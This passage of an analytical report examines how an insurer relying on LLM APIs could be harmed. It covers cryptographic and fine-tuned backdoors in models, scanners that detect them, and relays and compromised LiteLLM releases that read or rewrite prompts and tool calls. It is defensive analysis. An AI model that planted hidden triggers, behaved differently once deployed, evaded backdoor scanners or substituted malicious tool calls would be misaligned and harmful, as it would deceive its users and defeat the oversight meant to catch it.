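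The construction uses digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret signing key can compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the matching verification key can check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one for a new message in a feasible time.

The malicious trainer starts with an honestly trained classifier $h$ and treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a block of bits $\sigma$ with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

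$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To force an approval, the trainer sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w,y)$ with the secret key and writes the result into $\sigma$. The output is then $+1$, whatever $h$ would have returned. Signing with $y$ set to 1 instead gives $-1$, a refusal. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input, where $n$ is the length of the signature. Honest applicants have no realistic chance of submitting a valid signature by accident, so the bank sees the original classifier's accuracy.

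"Undetectable with query access" has an exact meaning here. Take any tester $A$ that sends inputs of its choice, sees the outputs and finally reports 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The tester's running time may grow only as a polynomial in $n$, the usual definition of feasible computation. Then

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde{h}}=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

which means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. The tester reports "backdoored" almost equally often for the clean classifier and the backdoored one. The proof is short. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature.

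The theorem depends on secure digital signatures, which exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is one that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography would fail without them.

The backdoor is also "non-replicable". A bank that catches several doctored applications cannot make another, because examples of valid signatures do not help anyone forge a new one. The bank can still resubmit the applications it caught and show that the classifier gives unexpected outputs for them.

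The guarantee is weaker against someone who can inspect the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so an inspector might find it, but still could not trigger the backdoor. They also built backdoors that are undetectable even to an inspector who has every weight, but only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. To plant these backdoors, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

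### How far the result extends to language models

The 2022 proofs cover classifiers and models that output a single number. An LLM takes in and writes text, which is harder for an attacker to alter unnoticed, because a person can see a changed word more easily than a change in the last digits of a number. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) handles this by assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The paper's main result makes a classifier's backdoor undetectable even to someone with all the weights, provided that the developer first obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

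*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to practice by building cryptographic checks into transformers, the type of network behind current LLMs. Even a defender with full access to the weights cannot trigger the backdoor before deployment. Draguns and colleagues concede that their backdoors are "not completely undetectable" to someone with the weights, so an auditor might notice something odd without learning what it does.

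Two papers from 2026 consider inspectors who have the weights of larger networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can backdoor a large class of deep feedforward networks so that the clean and backdoored versions are statistically almost identical. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is quite different from making a chatbot follow a hidden rule. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern architectures, but it concerns classifiers, and its claim of undetectability rests on a conjecture.

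A developer that serves its own LLM may not need any of these techniques. Its serving software could check each prompt for a valid signature and change the model's instructions when it finds one. The argument for undetectability does not depend on a neural network answering the queries, so it appears to apply here too, although Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove it for generated text.

However, a signature trigger fires only when an accomplice sends a signed input. This suits a fraudster with a doctored invoice, but it is useless to a developer who wants to underpay some group of honest policyholders, because they will never send the signature. To target them, the backdoor must respond to some feature of their ordinary letters, and a tester can in principle find that feature by sampling or guesswork.

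*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a developer cannot install a trigger with cryptographic strength if the backdoor enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model the rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with $m$ labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well.

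Kaneko tested this on four LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This result does little to help the insurer, who has neither the weights nor the good supply of labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender has. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who writes the check directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did.

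### Near matches and leaked triggers

Most backdoors researchers have built in LLMs are much cruder than a signature check, and they often fire when they should not. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by inserting random subsets of the trigger into models backdoored with a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive.

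*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

If one token of a three-token trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, a tester can search a 50,000-token vocabulary with 50,000 queries instead of $1.25 \times 10^{14}$. An API client could do that in an afternoon, provided that it can recognise the bad answer. But a developer with plenty of time may not be so careless. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can train the model to ignore near matches, and adversarial training had this effect in some of the Sleeper Agents experiments.

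Backdoored models also tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits this tendency. It works in four steps and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often respond by writing out poisoned training examples, trigger included. Second, it looks for fragments that recur across these outputs. Third, it places each fragment $x$ in front of some ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score:

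$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The score is low for a likely trigger. The first term measures how much the network uses the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt, since backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the other text. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its output, and the third measures how probable its usual answer remains. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

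Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the detection method on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the reconstructed trigger did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. But by the same calculation as for the insurer's tests, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21% with so few models.

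Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two earlier methods on 36 of the fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the fixed output from token probabilities. ICLScan, designed for black-box models, checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
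| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan's rates amount to finding 13 of the 36 models, against 31 for the scanner. It found any of them only when Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied the exact sentence the backdoor would produce. They were testing rivals to their own method, so the gap may somewhat overstate their method's advantage. An insurer with API access would not know the sentence and would probably find fewer than 13 of the 36.

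That insurer cannot use the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files and does not work on models available only through an API. Microsoft also recommends using it as one part of a defence and warns that it may miss other types of backdoor.

The researchers made nearly all the backdoored models themselves, using fine-tuning to implant backdoors of two known designs. A developer that edits the weights directly, as with JailbreakEdit, uses no poisoned training set, so the first step may have nothing to extract.

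### What other inspections of the weights can find

An auditor can sometimes get useful evidence without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds prompts related to the trigger. On a Llama model with a Sleeper Agents backdoor, the method's top-ranked phrases were about being deployed, although none of them activated the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it picked out requests to role-play an archaic character. A human auditor could use either result to narrow the search.

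Other methods read the model's activations, the intermediate values the network computes while processing a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that a simple classifier trained on these values distinguished triggered from ordinary behaviour in Sleeper Agents models with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered case higher than a random harmless one.) The classifier did not need examples of the trigger for training, but it can only detect a backdoor once a triggered prompt arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one beforehand. A developer who knows about the classifier might also train a backdoor to evade it.

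An auditor who already knows the trigger can learn a good deal about how it works from the weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German on a fixed trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so an auditor who disabled the first suspicious feature might leave the behaviour in place.

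Through the API, the insurer can at best screen prompts as they arrive. Yi and colleagues do this for jailbreak backdoors, using only the text the model returns. Such screening may stop a prompt that contains the trigger, but it doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

### Evidence other than queries

Since queries cannot rule out a backdoor, the insurer needs evidence from inside the developer's company or a reason to expect the developer to be honest. The most useful evidence is an independent audit with access to the weights. No audit could rule out a cryptographic backdoor, but the results so far suggest that a competent auditor would catch many backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning. A developer that expects an audit also has to work harder to hide a backdoor.

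The auditor has to examine the serving software as well as the weights, because the developer could put a hidden system prompt or a signature check there. The insurer would also need evidence that the servers run the same weights the auditor examined.

Training records can contain evidence of a backdoor that the weights do not reveal. They include the data, the code, the random numbers and a log of who changed each. If someone used poisoned examples to train a backdoor into the model, those examples should be in the data, where an auditor can search for them. Records are most convincing when the suspected attacker is a single insider, who may be able to alter the weights but not the company's logs. A company that sabotages its own model can leave the incriminating files out of the records.

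Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter form of record, a cryptographic proof that the developer ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can plant a backdoor. The larger obstacle is that the customer and developer must agree on the procedure and data in advance. A bank that only rents computing power could specify both, but an insurer that rents a general-purpose LLM is paying for the developer's choices about data and training, so it has no specification to check the proof against.

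Contractual liability gives no information about the model, but it raises the developer's cost of exposure, $C$ in the earlier inequality $pC > G$. The effect is small if the contract caps damages at a year's fees and a single altered decision can be worth more than that. The effect also depends on $p$, because the insurer has to prove what happened. The contract could therefore require the developer to keep every version of the model it serves, along with the system prompts, and to let an agreed auditor rerun disputed requests. The insurer would have to keep complete copies of its requests and the replies for the auditor to use.

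## The attacker on the channel, and what encryption excludes

An auditor who cleared the model's weights and the developer's servers could not vouch for the messages between those servers and the insurer. Many clients rely on encryption, which works very well against a stranger on the network but does not stop an intermediary that the client connects to.

### The Dolev-Yao attacker

The usual model of a network attacker comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). They wrote that encryption usually works against an eavesdropper who only listens, but that a badly designed protocol may still fail against an "active saboteur" who impersonates a user or alters messages. O'Reilly's *The Dolev-Yao model*, a textbook extract, describes an intruder who can delete, replay, fake and redirect messages, limited only by cryptography. This attacker can't decrypt a message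 or forge a signature without the right key.

Suppose a client encrypts a message $M$ so that only a server can read it, and attaches its name. The server decrypts $M$ and confirms receipt by encrypting $M$ for the named sender and sending it back. An attacker who intercepts the first message can replace the client's name with their own and forward it. The server then encrypts $M$ for the attacker, who reads it without breaking any cipher.

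The attacker needs their own key that the server recognises. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) allowed for this, since their saboteur "may be a legitimate user in the network". A relay is also a legitimate part of the network, and the client voluntarily sends it every message.

### What TLS guarantees

Calls to commercial LLM APIs normally travel over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. TLS protects one connection between two endpoints.

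The server first presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. The client's software, which comes with a list of trusted authorities, checks the authority's signature and compares the name in the certificate with the address it called. The two sides then exchange fresh values and use them to compute secret keys that an observer cannot work out. The server signs this exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, so an impostor who has only copied the certificate cannot produce a valid signature.

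From then on, both sides encrypt what they send and add a check that depends on the content and its position in the sequence. The sender uses a key $k$ to turn the $i$-th piece of text, $m_i$, into $c_i = \mathrm{Seal}_k(i, m_i)$. The recipient opens $c_i$ with the same key and rejects it if anyone has changed the content or the order.

| What a Dolev-Yao attacker tries | Result when TLS works |
|---|---|
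| Read a message | The attacker sees only ciphertext, its size and timing, and the server's network address |
| Change, insert, replay or reorder messages | The recipient rejects the data and closes the connection |
| Pose as the server | The client refuses to connect, because the attacker lacks the private key |
| Drop or delay messages | This succeeds, and the client sees a slow or failed call |

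TLS proves the server's identity to the client but usually doesn't prove the client's identity to the server. The insurer identifies itself with an API key, which it sends inside the encrypted connection. Anyone who steals that key can generally make calls in the insurer's name.

TLS protects data between the insurer's software and the server that holds the keys for the other end of the connection. At a large provider, that server may be a front-end machine that passes requests to others behind it, and the insurer's TLS connection does not cover anything beyond the front-end machine.

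### Four assumptions behind "nobody can alter my prompts"

A client might reasonably conclude: "The connection is encrypted, so nobody can alter my prompts." The argument needs four premises.

1. Nobody can alter a message in a TLS connection unnoticed without that connection's keys.
2. The client's software accepts a certificate only from the real owner of the address it calls.
3. The address in the client's settings is the one the client intended.
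4. The client intended to call the model provider directly.

If all four hold, nobody between the client and the provider can change a prompt or a reply unnoticed, but the provider still can, for instance by inserting a hidden system prompt after decryption.

The claim about TLS itself is the safest of the four. TLS implementations sometimes have flaws, but an attacker will usually find it easier to bypass the encryption than to break it.

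The claim about certificates fails more often. Many companies install their own certificate authority on staff computers so that a security appliance can decrypt outgoing traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The appliance can issue a certificate for any address, including the model provider's, and software on those computers accepts it. Anyone who takes over the appliance could rewrite the insurer's prompts. Programmers also sometimes switch off certificate checks to get past an error during testing. If that setting reaches the live system, an attacker on the network needs no valid certificate.

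The insurer can fix most of this, because it controls which authorities its software trusts. It can also "pin" the provider's key by accepting only a key recorded in advance. Pinning needs upkeep, because a pinned client stops working when the provider changes its key.

### When the address points to the attacker

An attacker who can change the API address in a client's settings doesn't need to break TLS. The attacker's server can have a valid certificate for its own domain, and the client will encrypt each prompt for that server.

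Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, show in *Caught in the Hook* how this could happen in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code reads some settings from a file in the project folder, so that colleagues who download the project share a configuration. Anyone who can contribute to the project can edit that file, and one of its settings is the address for all calls to Anthropic's API.

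Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed the address at a proxy on their own machine and watched the traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the prompt about trusting the project. The requests appeared to contain file names and recent commit messages, which are programmers' notes on their changes. Every request also carried the full API key in readable form. Downloading a malicious project and starting Claude Code in it was therefore enough to expose a programmer's key.

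Anthropic's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), confirms that Claude Code sent requests before the trust prompt. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025 and dates Anthropic's fix to 28 December. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user accepts the project. Since the fix only delays the requests, it presumably does not protect a user who accepts a malicious project.

The test showed that an attacker could steal a key, but it did not show one altering a prompt. However, an attacker who receives the requests could forward them to Anthropic and change the messages in both directions while the programmer keeps working. A stolen key also allows some tampering outside the channel. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that someone with the key could access, delete and upload files in a team's shared workspace. An attacker could therefore upload a document containing instructions for the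 model without altering any message in transit.

### The relay that the client chose

The last assumption, that the client calls the provider directly, is false for every client that uses a relay. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two attackers who can occupy the same position between client and model.

- **The intruder** has no authorisation. To read or change the traffic, an intruder must break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the route, all of which TLS is meant to prevent or make useless.
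- **The authorised relay** receives the traffic because the client configured its software that way. It decrypts each message legitimately and has nothing to break.

Luo and colleagues exclude the intruder from their experiments and study the relay. The client intends to let the relay read its messages, since the relay needs to see at least the model name to know where to send a request, but does not intend to let it edit them. TLS cannot enforce this limit because it has no way to grant read-only access.

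Suppose the insurer and the relay share a key $k_1$, and the relay and the provider share a key $k_2$. The provider seals a reply $m$ with $k_2$, and the relay opens it. The relay then has to seal a reply with $k_1$ for the insurer, and it can seal either $m$ or a different reply $m'$. The insurer's software opens either one without an error because the relay used the correct key. The check proves that the relay sent the text, but not that the provider wrote it.

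Luo and colleagues describe how a relay affects software that acts on a model's replies. They split a response into $r = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the text a person reads and $c$ is the part the software executes, such as a tool call. On a direct connection, the software runs $c$ only if it came from the model's server $S$, written $\mathrm{auth}_S(c) = 1$. The software doesn't check this itself, because TLS has already established who sent the message. When a relay joins the path, the software still runs $c$, but nothing verifies that it came from $S$. The software will therefore run any substitute $c'$ in the right format, including a payment with a swapped account number.

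Luo and colleagues stress that even honest relays have this weakness, because it comes from the relay's position, not its conduct. They conclude that clients need a new protocol rather than stricter vetting. That goes a little far for a client that has to choose a relay today. Vetting cannot remove the power to rewrite, but it may well reduce the chance that someone uses it, and tests have found that some commercial relays do rewrite.

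Encrypting the whole message from client to provider would remove the attacker's power, but it would also hide the model name that the relay needs for routing. A protocol could instead leave the routing information readable and have the provider sign the tool call.

The arrangement is easy to set up. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 applications that send the most traffic through OpenRouter and found 25 in which a user-chosen endpoint would make sense. Of those, 23 (92%) accept the user's own credentials or a custom address. The paper's abstract instead gives "roughly 88%" and describes it as the share of mainstream agents that use this configuration. The survey counts programs that permit the setting, so it doesn't show how many clients depend on a relay.

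### Why a chain of relays hides the culprit

The relay the insurer chooses may buy access from another relay. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a request can pass through several relays before it reaches a model provider. The client configures only the first and cannot see the rest of the route.

A longer chain of relays gives an attacker more places to intercept traffic. If each relay independently had a 2% chance of being malicious or compromised, a chain of three would have a $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$ chance of containing at least one such relay.

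It also makes an alteration hard to trace. Suppose a reply passes from the provider through relays C, B and A, in that order, and B changes the account number in a payment. A honestly forwards what it received, so A's log contains the false number, while C's log contains the true one. But B can log that it received the false number from C.

An investigator who obtained all three logs could narrow the change down to B or C, but could not tell from the logs which of them made it. A matching record from the provider would not clear C, which could have logged the true number and sent the false one. The insurer would have trouble getting all three logs, because it has a contract only with A and may not know that B and C exist.

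### Two compromised releases of LiteLLM

An insurer can avoid outside relay companies by running relay software on its own servers. LiteLLM, a popular open-source program from BerriAI, gives applications a single format for calling more than a hundred model providers. A programmer can build it into an application as a library or run it as a separate gateway that stores the insurer's API keys and forwards its calls. The insurer then operates the relay itself but still runs code written by other people.

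On 24 March and 21 October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which programmers install Python software.

Sources disagree about how the March attack began. Help Net Security attributes it to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one so that an installer fetches the attacker's package instead. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a program that scanned LiteLLM's code for security problems before each release. LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version and received a compromised copy. That copy ran in an environment that held the passwords and tokens for publishing LiteLLM, and the attackers obtained them.

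LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attackers seem to have bypassed the normal release process and uploaded their packages straight to PyPI. This fits a stolen publishing token, since the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name, rather than dependency confusion, which relies on two packages sharing a name in different places. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff call their explanation a "present understanding", but the two organisations closest to the evidence agree on it, and Help Net Security's version is very probably wrong.

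*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a careless mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly and removed the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token that gave control over all the code LiteLLM keeps on GitHub. The attacker then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

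Normally, an engineer at LiteLLM started a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule a few days before the attack so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the first token would have let the attacker switch off the rule anyway.

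Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports the company's initial suspicion that the attacker had exploited a recently patched vulnerability and taken the tokens from logs. Wang's later report replaces that account.

| | 24 March 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| What the attacker stole first | publishing credentials | an unrevoked master key, then GitHub tokens |
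| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | over 119,000 | about 49,000 |
| Official ready-to-run (Docker) images | unaffected | malicious for just over two and a half hours |

The March time and download count come from PyPI. LiteLLM says its packages were live for "about 40 minutes", but PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. The October times come from Help Net Security, and the October download count comes from the security company Wiz, as reported by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

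PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time of the March attack defaulted to the newest version. An insurer that had pinned the version number in its own systems would have avoided both attacks, unless it upgraded during those few hours.

Both malicious releases stole credentials. The March code collected cloud passwords, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. The October code took similar material, searched for the login files of several AI programming agents, and tried to extract stored credentials from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Wiz found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wang found that, inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to model providers' APIs.

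None of these accounts mentions an altered prompt or reply. The attackers could probably have made such changes. In March they placed malicious code in the program that runs the gateway, and according to Help Net Security, this code had access to every request and response on affected systems. The October release could also load tools for running further commands. But the evidence suggests that these attackers wanted credentials, and it would be wrong to cite either incident as a case of tampering with LLM traffic.

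### Taking over a genuine gateway

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's genuine code. Check Point described two on 13 October, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* summarises them.

- **A missing permission check** (CVE-2026-35029) let any user of the gateway change its configuration, which could lead to control of the whole server.
- **A redirection flaw** (CVE-2026-59823) let a user send the gateway's outgoing requests to a different server, along with the company's API keys.

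The redirection flaw resembles the one in Claude Code, except that one user's request could expose a key that the whole company relied on.

Some coverage made the flaws sound newer and worse than they were. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* calls both "critical", but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10, which count as high and medium. Exploiting either flaw requires an account on the gateway. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that LiteLLM had already fixed both, with the second fix arriving in version 1.83.9 on 17 April. A company that kept its gateway up to date had been safe from both flaws for almost six months when Check Point published the details.

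But a company might not know it has a gateway to update. Cybernews notes that other AI products include LiteLLM, so it may be running where nobody deliberately installed it.

In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers had exploited another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's server. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) adds that a second flaw, in software that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, could let attackers do this without a key. No details of the attacks were public.

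Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* comes closest to showing how such a takeover affects prompts and replies. The researchers combined three further flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the server. They then showed that the compromised gateway could insert tool calls of their choosing into the replies it delivered to agents such as Claude Code. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a takeover also exposes every prompt and response that passes through the gateway. The client's TLS connection would still work as intended during such an attack, because it ends at the gateway the attacker controls.

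An insurer that runs its own relay therefore removes one possible attacker, the relay company, but becomes responsible for keeping everyone else out. This is probably worthwhile for a large insurer with a competent security team. A small firm that installs a relay and doesn't maintain it may be worse off than if it used a well-run commercial service.

### What a channel attacker cannot do

A channel attacker cannot change the model's weights, so an added instruction affects only the calls that carry it. A relay can send the insurer's request to a different model, perhaps one with a backdoor, but the model the insurer paid for stays unchanged on the provider's servers.

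An alteration can still have effects after the attacker loses access, because API clients often resend the earlier conversation with each new request. If a relay inserts a false statement into one reply, the insurer's software may store it and keep sending it to the model, even after the insurer switches to a direct connection. To remove the alteration, the insurer has to delete the stored conversations as well as stop using the relay.

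A channel attacker also cannot reach clients whose messages take another route. If a rival insurer uses the same model through a direct connection, with the right address and working certificate checks, a malicious relay has no access to that insurer's claims. A direct connection is therefore a strong precaution for an insurer that sends bank details and medical histories, and the insurer gives up only the convenience of a single account for several providers.

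A direct connection protects messages only after they leave the insurer's software. The October version of LiteLLM ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. An insurer that called its provider directly but had that version installed on the same machine could have had its API key stolen before TLS encrypted anything.

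## What intermediaries have been shown to change

Nobody has reported that the attackers behind the two malicious LiteLLM releases altered an answer. Researchers have tested what alterations can do by acting as the hostile intermediary, changing prompts or replies in transit and recording what the client ends up with. Others have opened accounts with public relays and looked for changes. The experiments measure fairly precisely how much damage an alteration does, while the tests of public relays give a rougher estimate of how often relays make one.

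### Questions altered on the way to the model

*Injecting Falsehoods* tested an attacker who can add text to a question but cannot alter the model or its reply. It used three sets of factual questions and published 3,000 of them, each with its correct answer and a false statement on the same subject. The model had to answer without consulting any documents.

They tried three kinds of addition. The first told the model to give a wrong answer. The second put a false statement before the question, such as a sentence crediting Marie Curie with a Nobel Prize that Barbara McClintock won. The third put an unrelated fact there, to test whether distraction alone was enough.

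Write $g(q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$, and let $\Phi(q,a)$ be 1 if $a$ is the correct answer and 0 if it is not. An alteration $\chi$ matters only for questions the model would otherwise get right, so it succeeds when

$$\Phi(q, g(q)) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(q, g(\chi(q))) = 0$$

The crudest addition, an instruction to answer wrongly, worked best, succeeding up to 85.3% of the time. By this definition of success, a model that normally gets 80% of the questions right would get only about 12% right at that rate.

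The model could answer the questions correctly, but it followed the instructions in its input and could not detect that the last sentence came from someone other than the user. The finding therefore does not show that the model's memory is weak.

The insurer's assistant is probably easier to mislead than these figures suggest. A false statement in the prompt about who won a Nobel Prize may conflict with what the model learned in training. But the model learned nothing about a plumber's invoice for €2,450, so if a relay changes the figure to €1,450 before it reaches the model, nothing in the model conflicts with the change.

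The model's responses had unusually high uncertainty when the instruction to answer wrongly succeeded. The researchers also trained random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, to distinguish attacked questions from untouched ones by this uncertainty. The best average AUROC was about 94.8%.

That is a good result for a simple detector, but the insurer may not be able to use it. The detector presumably needs token probabilities to measure uncertainty, and several of the strongest models no longer return them. A relay that handles the reply could also invent the probabilities, although this attacker could not. Altering the question also helps the attacker because the model itself writes the false answer, so even a provider's signature on the reply would be genuine.

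### Replies altered after the model has finished

A relay that changes the reply doesn't need to mislead the model at all. Luo and colleagues built such a relay and measured how often its changes got past the client. As before, $c$ is the part of a reply $r$ that the software executes, and $c'$ and $r'$ are the altered versions. Their attack succeeds when

$$\mathrm{exec}(c') \neq \mathrm{exec}(c) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{view}(r') \approx \mathrm{view}(r)$$

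where $\mathrm{view}$ covers everything a developer would inspect afterwards. In other words, the software does something the model did not ask for, and the record still looks right. To keep it looking right, the relay has the same model reword the text around the altered part. An auditor who checks whether the prose sounds like the model will find that it does, because the model wrote it.

Luo and colleagues ran their main tests on programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that show whether a proposed fix works. They used the reports for Django, a framework for building websites, and added a security check that the agent never saw. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fixes defeated this check while still passing the public tests, so the bug would have looked fixed to a developer.

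When the experiment was repeated on APPS, a much larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour. That percentage excludes altered solutions that failed the tests, so it isn't the attack's overall success rate. It does show that passing those tests is little evidence of security, which they weren't written to check.

Likewise, an insurer that checks only the policy and the amount on a payment request would miss a changed account number.

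Luo and colleagues also tested general-purpose agents with five leading models. On Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks for measuring attacks on agents, the relay misdirected the agent while the user's own task still finished in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The gap arises because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instruction, which its developer has probably trained it to resist, whereas the relay changes the model's answer after it is produced. Better training should therefore lower the prompt-injection figure but leave the relay's figure about the same.

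These results are for a capable attacker. Luo and colleagues' relay chose changes that fitted each task, and they deliberately excluded conspicuous ones, such as destructive commands or swapped software packages. The polishing uses the client's own key, so a client with its own account at the provider might notice more calls on the bill than it made.

### What coding agents go on to execute

An altered tool call does no harm if the agent refuses to run it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the programming agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode refuse such calls.

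Agents are hard to compare because the same model rarely gives the same reply twice. Fu and colleagues therefore recorded an ordinary session and replayed the model's replies, altering only one, at a randomly chosen turn. Any difference in what the agent did came from that alteration. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. They inserted each call into three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which makes 1,200 runs for every combination of agent and attack.

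In one of these runs, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries. It read the relevant rule and its tests. At the fourth turn, the altered reply contained an instruction to download an unrelated script from the internet and run it. The agent ran the script without triggering a review.

The relay delivered its malicious calls in four ways. The table also gives results for two added defences that Fu and colleagues tried on Claude Code.

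| What the relay did to the reply | Blocked with no added defence | Blocked by an allow-list | Blocked by a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a malicious call | 0% | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Added a malicious call to the genuine ones | 0% | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Added a call and reworded the explanation to match | 0% | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Regenerated the whole reply around the call | 0% | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

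In this test, all four agents ran in modes that approve every action automatically, so no person or program could reject one. The zeros therefore show only that the agents have no built-in way to detect a changed reply.

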